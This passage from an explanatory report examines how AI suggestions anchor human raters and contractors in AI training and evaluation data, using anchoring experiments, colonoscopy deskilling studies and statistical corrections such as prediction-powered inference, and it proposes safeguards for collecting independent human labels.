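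According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises that report, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one contractor said that "tons" had been caught. The rules for people who audit other contractors' work forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and forbid auditors to use AI themselves, including the writing tool Grammarly. Auditors have to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell contractors what gave them away. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects.

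HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding in Artificial Intelligence") summarises New Scientist interviews in which other trainers describe getting around such rules. One woman said that only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Another first used a language model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income over a mistake, and then found it easier to run everything through one. A man who had used AI against the rules was later promoted to catch others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

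These are a handful of anonymous accounts, so they show that the practice exists and that companies try to stop it, but not how common it is. They also don't show what share of any company's feedback comes from people alone, people with AI help, or AI alone. A company that bans contractors from using their own chatbots can still show them its own model's suggestions, so a ban doesn't mean the feedback comes from people alone.

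Raters can also produce bad labels without using AI. IBTimes Australia reports that another contractor told 404 Media they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Random choices mostly add noise, which more labels can average out, but deliberately wrong choices push the reward model in the wrong direction, as errors copied from an AI do.

### Two views of what people are needed for

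In the fact-checking work described earlier, Jain and colleagues argue that training needs human judgment because it comes from outside the model. They call human feedback critical for aligning AI with human values, and warn that poor feedback can reward answers that only look good. Their method of combining people with an AI fact-checker worked partly because the two tended to make mistakes on different sentences. If raters had copied the fact-checker, sending them its doubtful cases would not have helped.

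Veselovsky and colleagues make a related argument about what the data is for. They borrowed their task from an earlier study of how information gets lost when people summarise a text. A machine's summary can't show that, however good it is. The same is often true of preference labels. If a developer wants to know which answer people prefer, they need to measure human opinion, and a model's judgment is at best a prediction of it.

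The opposing view is that most training needs far fewer human labels than it once did. An early and influential case for it was *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Their method has two stages:

1. A model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.
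2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices replace human preference labels for harmlessness in training the reward model.

The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People write the principles, and in the original version they also supplied the preference labels for helpfulness. The method still uses human judgment, but it replaced tens of thousands of small decisions with a few general ones.

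Written principles have an advantage over anchored labels because anyone can read them and argue about them. Their weakness is that they have to be interpreted. Two people who agree that an answer should be "respectful" may disagree about whether a blunt correction qualifies, and the model's interpretation decides thousands of such cases. To find out whether that interpretation matches people's, a developer has to compare the model's choices with choices made by people who haven't seen the model's.

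Automatic checks need even fewer raters. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, compare the final answer to a math problem with a known one, or verify each step of a formal proof. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely with such rewards for mathematics and code. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek still relied on reward models meant to capture human preferences.

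Another argument for AI raters is that they are often more accurate than the people they replace, as the Gemini fact-checker was overall. Researchers could establish this only because carefully selected people had already labelled the sentences. The result supports replacing crowdworkers for most of the work, but not doing without a human standard. If the people who set that standard had copied the fact-checker, their labels couldn't have shown whether it was accurate.

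### Which tasks still need independent people

The opposing view is largely right where a reliable automatic check exists. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, a person's opinion of its validity adds little. People still have to decide whether the check measures what they want, since a program can pass every test and still do something its user never asked for. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong. A person who works out what the tests should cover before seeing the model's tests may notice this. That takes one careful review per set of tests, not one per answer.

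Factual claims are less clear-cut, because the evidence can be hard to find or interpret even when a claim is checkable in principle. AI can do most of the labelling here, but people need to check its doubtful verdicts and a sample of its confident ones.

Medicine, law and similar fields often have no check that gives a result soon enough to use in training. A patient's recovery months later is some evidence about the treatment the doctor chose, but little about the one the doctor rejected. Even if a model is better than the average expert, some experts may have knowledge it lacks. The cancer specialists in Boston agreed only slightly better than chance when they wrote their own replies to patients. A developer who saw only their edited drafts would have missed most of that disagreement, including any part of it that reflected real knowledge. Because expert labels are expensive, it is sensible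 to buy fewer of them and make sure they are independent.

The case for independent human raters is strongest on questions of contested values. There may be no correct answer to whether a chatbot should encourage someone to confront an estranged parent, so a developer can measure how opinion divides but not whether raters are accurate. Language models are a poor substitute for human raters on such questions because their opinions are less diverse than people's, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite. If raters adopt the model's opinion, minority views shrink in the data, and people will seem to agree more than they do.

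Developers need not train on whatever most people prefer. Raters may like flattery, for example, and a written principle against it could produce a better model than their votes would. But developers have to know what people prefer before they can deliberately overrule it.

### Why a small blind set can beat a large anchored one

The dispute is partly about two different quantities, the number of human labels and their independence. More labels reduce random error, but they don't reduce a bias that all of them share. For a question such as what share of people prefer answer A, the typical distance between the measured share and the true one is:

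typical error = √(bias² + p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people, each giving one label, and p is the share of labels that favour A. The formula assumes a random sample of the relevant population. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A when they judge alone. An AI suggests B, and one in five of those who would have chosen A switch to B. The expected share choosing A falls to 48 percent, a bias of 12 points.

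| Labels | Expected share for A | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 blind | 60 percent | 12 points | 12 points |
| 400 blind | 60 percent | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100,000 anchored | 48 percent | 0.2 points | 12 points |

In this invented case, 17 blind labels are about as informative as 100,000 anchored ones, and 400 are far more informative. The large set looks very precise, so a developer could be very confident that most people prefer B. The advantage of blind labels depends on the size of the bias. If suggestions moved the result by only two points, it would take about 600 blind labels to match the large set.

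A few hundred labels are enough to measure opinion on one question, or how often a model is wrong on one kind of task, but too few to teach a reward model to judge thousands of different requests. So one can consistently believe that AI should supply most of the labels used in training and that independent people should supply the ones used to check it. The next section covers how to combine the two statistically.

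Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham says in the HuffPost Greece article that a dataset with even 10 percent human material can avoid "model collapse", in which models trained on AI output deteriorate badly. He thinks collapse is probably not happening in practice. That may be reassuring about the quality of future models' output, but a model could stay fluent and capable while keeping an error that no rater ever contradicted. And if a tenth of the labels are independent but the developer can't tell which tenth, the developer can't use them to check the rest.

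Where a developer recruits can therefore matter more than how many people it recruits. In a survey like Xu and Malkin's, 50 people from Prolific would probably have included more who answered for themselves than 200 from Mechanical Turk.

### Whether people lose the ability to judge alone

Labeling even a small blind set requires raters who can still do the task without help. If regular assistance erodes that ability, hiding the AI's suggestion won't recover the judgment a rater would once have made.

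The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

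They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

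Because this was a before-and-after study, something other than AI could have caused the drop in adenoma detection. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were rushing.

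Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. This could mean better doctors had more skill to lose, or only that unusually high figures tend to come down. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it, so the tool seemed to help. But both figures were below the 28.4 percent rate before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if its regular use has made the comparison group worse. Experiments with raters could have the same problem if the unassisted group normally works with AI suggestions.

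In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their effort. A doctor who relies on a tool to spot growths might concentrate on seeing the whole bowel lining or on deciding what each growth is. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no sign that doctors got better at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

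Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

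| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool. It is also unclear whether the inexperienced doctors kept what they had gained with it. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The study can't rule out a modest loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, and the inexperienced doctors had months of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

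An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that likewise found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved faster. The study was done at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps regular use makes people less watchful, but they recover once they stop. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word, since the doctors would still have had the skill. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Okumura study, in which doctors also worked both with and without AI, doesn't fit it well.

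It would matter for how developers collect blind labels. A rater who sees suggestions on most items but not on a few is in the same position as the Polish doctors. The rater's answers on those few items might underestimate what the rater, or people who never see suggestions, could do.

None of these studies involved raters, and the comparison is loose. Finding a growth in moving video depends on constant visual attention, while a rater can reread a paragraph as often as necessary. Raters also change jobs and projects more often than doctors change specialties, so many may never use one tool for long. For them, the bigger risk may be that they never learn to judge alone. Jain's raters became considerably more accurate without assistance as they gained practice. A fairly simple experiment could test whether people who practise only with suggestions on the screen improve as much.

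## Ways to keep human judgments independent

The surest way to get an independent judgment is to ask for it before the rater sees any AI output. Developers often can't afford to do that for every item, and people may judge hard items badly without help. So developers look for ways to keep some of the AI's help while reducing, or at least measuring, its influence on the rater. Earlier sections covered a few of these, such as showing quotations without a verdict, sending people only the AI's low-confidence cases, presenting arguments for both sides, and changing the reward for accuracy or the effort it takes to disagree.

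### Warnings

Warning raters about anchoring takes almost no effort. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning on six analysts who labelled topics in improvement plans written by school principals. Each analyst worked on some plans without help, some with a language model's suggestions, and the rest with both suggestions and a warning. The warning explained what anchoring is, mentioned evidence that such suggestions cause it, and asked analysts to be "extra critical".

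| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54.6 percent | 73.4 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the AI by about 19 points, and adding a warning lowered it by only two. Akter and colleagues conclude that a simple warning is not enough. Analysts also worked fastest with the warning, which is unexpected if it made them more critical, but they did the plans with warnings last and may have been faster because of practice.

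The design may have made the warning look less effective than it is, because two of the six analysts had read it in an earlier stage, before they worked on the plans without a warning. With so few analysts, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit.

Akter and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often analysts used each topic, which they take as a sign that analysts didn't rely on the AI too much. But that test compares how many paragraphs received each topic, not which ones. Analysts could have moved many labels from one paragraph to another without changing the totals.

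The Google DeepMind raters who checked sentences for accuracy saw several warnings about trusting the AI too much, but still followed its wrong verdicts. A likely reason is that the warnings didn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so a rater who heeded them could only become more sceptical of every verdict, including the correct ones.

### Judging first and seeing the AI second

A rater who answers before seeing a suggestion can't use it as a starting point. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this method and two others meant to make people think. They showed 199 crowdworkers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button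 to see the suggestion.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with an average of 48 percent under the three other designs. Those designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. People who had no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost when the suggestion was shown right away.

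Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56 percent with immediate suggestions and 57 percent with the other three designs. These averages suggest that those three designs lowered accuracy by about five points on questions where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain where it was wrong. The three didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay or a button.

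Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes. Their evidence is mostly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. In the direct comparison, people found the more demanding designs more complex but were about as willing to use them (3.6 on a five-point scale) as the design that showed the AI's answer immediately (3.8). A developer should expect some complaints, but this study gives little reason to expect people to reject the more demanding designs.

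Experts reacted differently in a later test. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after entering their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. On findings where experts usually agree, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent, compared with 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 percent, compared with 96).

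Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output didn't take noticeably longer, though working speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. They also found the AI less useful. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing its output, and revised about 5 percent of the ones that disagreed with it, so their final labels were almost the same as blind labels. That is ideal for independence, but the radiologists missed most of the help they could have had from an AI that was more accurate than they were (94 percent, compared with 90).

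Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found much higher adoption among 449 freelancers with experience in data work. They sorted blurred images into 16 categories, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. In the group that worked under ordinary conditions, people switched to the AI's answer in 64 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 79 percent. Switching often was sensible because they knew how accurate the AI was.

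*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts' final estimates lay on average about halfway between their independent first estimates and the AI's, and that time pressure strengthened the AI's influence. Making raters answer first may therefore help less if they also have to hurry.

Having raters answer before they see the AI's suggestion preserves their own judgments, even if they later change their answers. The first answer is a blind label, and comparing it with the second shows what the suggestion changed. The developer can then directly calculate the adoption rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the rater switched to the AI's answer.

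If raters answer once before seeing the AI's output and again afterward, the developer can compare how much the output changed the answers of different raters, on different topics or with different versions of the screen. Without the first answers, the developer needs a separate group that doesn't see the output, and learns only about group averages. Recchia and colleagues could measure how far people deferred to a chatbot because they had recorded everyone's probability estimates before the conversation. The developer can also use the first answers to test the model, and the second ones where accuracy matters more than independence.

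Having raters answer before they see the AI's answer fails if they don't take the first answer seriously because they know help is coming. Almog tried to prevent this by letting people choose only between their first answer and the AI's, so they couldn't enter a careless guess and work out the right answer later. First answers can also drift toward the AI's over time, as they did when people judged faces alongside a biased network. The method suits labels better than drafts. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, some people who worked with faulty drafts kept the AI's text beside their own correct answer, even though the two conflicted.

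A quicker variant is to show the material first and the suggestion second, without asking for an answer in between. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor either before or after background information, then estimated a quantity. An estimate scored 0 if it equaled the anchor and 1 if it was as far from the anchor as the true value. Scores averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. The later anchor seems to have had less influence, but it still had some. The result needs checking, because the reported effect size of 0.52 doesn't fit these averages, which imply about 0.8.

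### Planted errors

To find out how many wrong suggestions get past raters, a developer can plant some:

1. Experts label a set of items blind, and the developer keeps those on which they agree.
2. The developer gives some of these items a wrong suggestion and others a right one.
3. Raters receive them among their ordinary work, with nothing to set them apart.
4. The developer counts how many wrong suggestions raters accept and how many right ones they reject, then restores the experts' labels.

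The first count estimates undercorrection and the second overcorrection. Suppose raters accept 31 of 50 planted errors. The estimated undercorrection is 31/50, or 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of:

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) = 0.62 ± 0.13

The true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 75 percent. Halving that margin would take 200 planted errors. The formula assumes that the 50 decisions are independent, so if one careless rater made half of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

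If the model gets 500 of 10,000 items wrong and raters accept 62 percent of those errors, 310 wrong labels will end up in the dataset. The interval gives a range of about 243 to 377. To find out how many of these wrong labels the suggestions caused, the developer also has to give the planted items to blind raters.

Planted errors add little work, since 50 in a batch of 1,000 items take up about 5 percent of the raters' time. A bigger problem is that they may be easier to spot than real errors, because changing a digit is much easier than inventing a plausible misunderstanding. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, planting only wrong digits would have given an undercorrection rate of 18 percent, although raters accepted 69 percent of the suggestions that broke a rule.

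The best planted errors are therefore the model's own past mistakes, in the proportions in which it makes them. Even these will be somewhat too easy to catch, because they include only mistakes that some expert noticed. Nobody seems to have compared in print how often raters accept planted and natural errors in the same job, so how much easier the planted ones are to catch is unknown.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The translators who saw planted nonsense accepted fewer of the tool's highlights immediately afterwards. A developer may welcome the extra caution, but the measured rate will then underestimate acceptance in batches without planted errors.

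### A blind random sample with a statistical correction

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but the developer often wants a different number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would find acceptable. A model can label all the answers cheaply, but its labels may be biased. Blind human labels avoid the model's bias but are expensive.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. People label a small random sample, and the developer uses the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the model's average:

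estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model label) on the blind sample

Suppose a model marks 60 percent of 100,000 answers as acceptable. The developer picks 500 at random and has people label them without seeing the model's labels. On these 500, people's acceptance rate is 8 percentage points lower than the model's. The estimate for all 100,000 answers is therefore 60 − 8, or 52 percent.

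The margin of error depends on how much the gap varies from item to item:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is the number of items in the blind sample and N is the number the model labelled. If the 8-point gap comes from 60 answers that only the model accepted and 20 that only people accepted, the margin is 3.4 points. The 500 human labels alone would have a margin of 4.4 points, and it would take about 800 human labels to match the margin of the combined estimate.

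All of this depends on people labeling the sample without seeing the model's labels. If the same people saw the model's labels first and adopted them in 80 percent of conflicts, only 12 of the 60 disagreements in one direction would remain, and 4 of the 20 in the other.

| | Blind sample | Anchored sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between people and model | −8 points | −1.6 points |
| Corrected estimate | 52 percent | 58.4 percent |
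| Margin of error | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 95 percent interval | 48.6 to 55.4 percent | 56.8 to 60.0 percent |

The anchored estimate is more than six points too high, yet it looks twice as precise, because people who copy a model rarely differ from it. The developer could not detect the problem from the calculation alone. Raters who secretly consult the model cause the same kind of error. If they copy it in a third of the cases where they disagree with it, the estimate rises to 54.7 percent.

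The basic method can also do worse than human labels alone when the model is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how far the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = λ × model's average over all items + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the blind sample

The estimate doesn't use the model when λ is 0 and is the same as the original method when λ is 1. The developer calculates the best value from the data. In the example, it is about 0.7, which reduces the margin from 3.4 to 3.2 points.

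*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this version to compare translation systems and tests it on six datasets from translation competitions. The paper shows that when the model labels far more items than people do, the share of human labels it saves is roughly the square of its correlation with people's judgments. When two translation systems are compared, this is the correlation between the model's and people's score differences on the same passage. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9 percent of the human labels, and a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40 percent.

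Anchoring also distorts this calculation. In the example with the chatbot's answers, the model reduces the number of human labels needed by about 47 percent, but the reduction appears to be 87 percent when calculated from the anchored sample. A developer who believed the higher figure would cut the number of human labels when they most needed better ones.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which of the other 99,500 labels are wrong. It treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove a mistake that blind raters share. The basic version needs a random sample, so labels collected only for cases where the AI was unsure don't qualify. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model hasn't learned from the sample, so a team can't train the model on the blind labels and then reuse them for the correction. With few labels, the margins of error become unreliable, and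 Gao and colleagues propose a different significance test for such cases.

### Keeping the test away from the model

A model gains an unfair advantage if its output influences the test, as in the experiment with the two parsers. People who write test questions and answers should therefore not see the output of any model that will be tested on them.

The model can also gain this advantage later, when the builders look for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 40 of these correctly but makes the same mistake as the key on the other ten. If the builders recheck only the questions where the model and the key disagree, as is natural, they will find the 40 errors that counted against the model and miss the ten that counted in its favour. Each correction is justified, but together they raise the model's score by four percentage points,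 while a rival model that answered those ten questions correctly is still marked wrong on them.

To avoid this, the builders can also recheck a random sample of questions where the model and the answer key agree. When the two differ, the person who decides between them shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

Keeping question writers from seeing the model under test costs more because it requires a second team. The writers may also make the questions too easy for the model. The second team can run the model and tell the writers which topics need harder questions, without showing them its answers. Separation doesn't help if the writers use another chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the model under test.

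### Suggestions from several models

A rater who sees answers from two models has to choose between them when they disagree, and can't simply approve one. But when the models agree, the rater may trust them more, even if both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 120 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and 60 of these errors are shared. The models disagree on 120 questions, and on each of these, one of the two answers is right. On the 60 shared errors, the rater sees the same wrong answer twice. Adding a third model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first two.

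A better use of several models may be to show each rater one suggestion, from a model chosen at random. Raters then anchor on different answers, so a majority vote can cancel some of the copied mistakes. The developer can also measure anchoring without any blind labels. On questions where the models disagree:

adoption rate = share choosing A's answer when shown A − share choosing A's answer when shown B

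If 70 percent of raters choose model A's answer when they see it and 30 percent choose it when they see model B's answer instead, the adoption rate is the difference, 40 percent. This calculation assumes that there are two possible answers and that raters adopt suggestions from both models equally often. The design follows from the simple adoption model used earlier but still needs testing in a real labelling project. The design gives no information about errors that both models make.

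### Records of what each rater saw

Most of these safeguards need a record for every label. It should include the suggestion shown, the model version that produced it, when it appeared, any confidence figure or evidence shown with it, and the rater's first and final answers. Without this record, a developer who later discovers that a model was unreliable can't tell which labels it influenced, and someone who buys or inherits the dataset can't tell which labels raters made without seeing a suggestion.

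Raters can behave differently when an evaluator sees a record of how often they switch to the AI's answer. In Almog's study, a recruitment specialist scored freelancers who hoped for a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for one group, but also saw how often the other workers had switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched in about 56 percent of disagreements, compared with 64 percent in the first group, and their final accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 79.1 percent.

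The workers switched less often even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time. They didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to reject, so the effect was much like ignoring some at random. Their worry had some basis, because when Almog later asked rehired workers to score other people's records, those workers penalised three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

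Almog recorded the switches in every group and varied only whether the specialist could see them. This suggests that a developer can keep detailed records with less harm by withholding them from whoever decides on pay and rehiring. The records still won't show whether a rater consulted a chatbot in another window.

### Which safeguard suits which task

No study seems to have compared all of these safeguards on the same task, so the pairings below are a judgment based on results from separate studies.

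| Task | Suitable safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling many items with clear answers | AI suggestions, plus a blind random sample and a correction | Fixes averages, not individual labels |
| Comparing answers to train a reward model | Preference recorded before any AI verdict appears | First answers may be careless or drift over time |
| Reviewing a very accurate model | Planted errors taken from its real mistakes | Misses the kinds of error that no expert has noticed |
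| Building a test | Blind labels from people who haven't seen the model's output | Cost, and questions that may be too easy |
| Editing drafts | Some answers written by comparable experts without a draft | Experts may leave out things they know to save time |
| Measuring opinion on contested values | No suggestions at all | Raters may consult a chatbot on their own |
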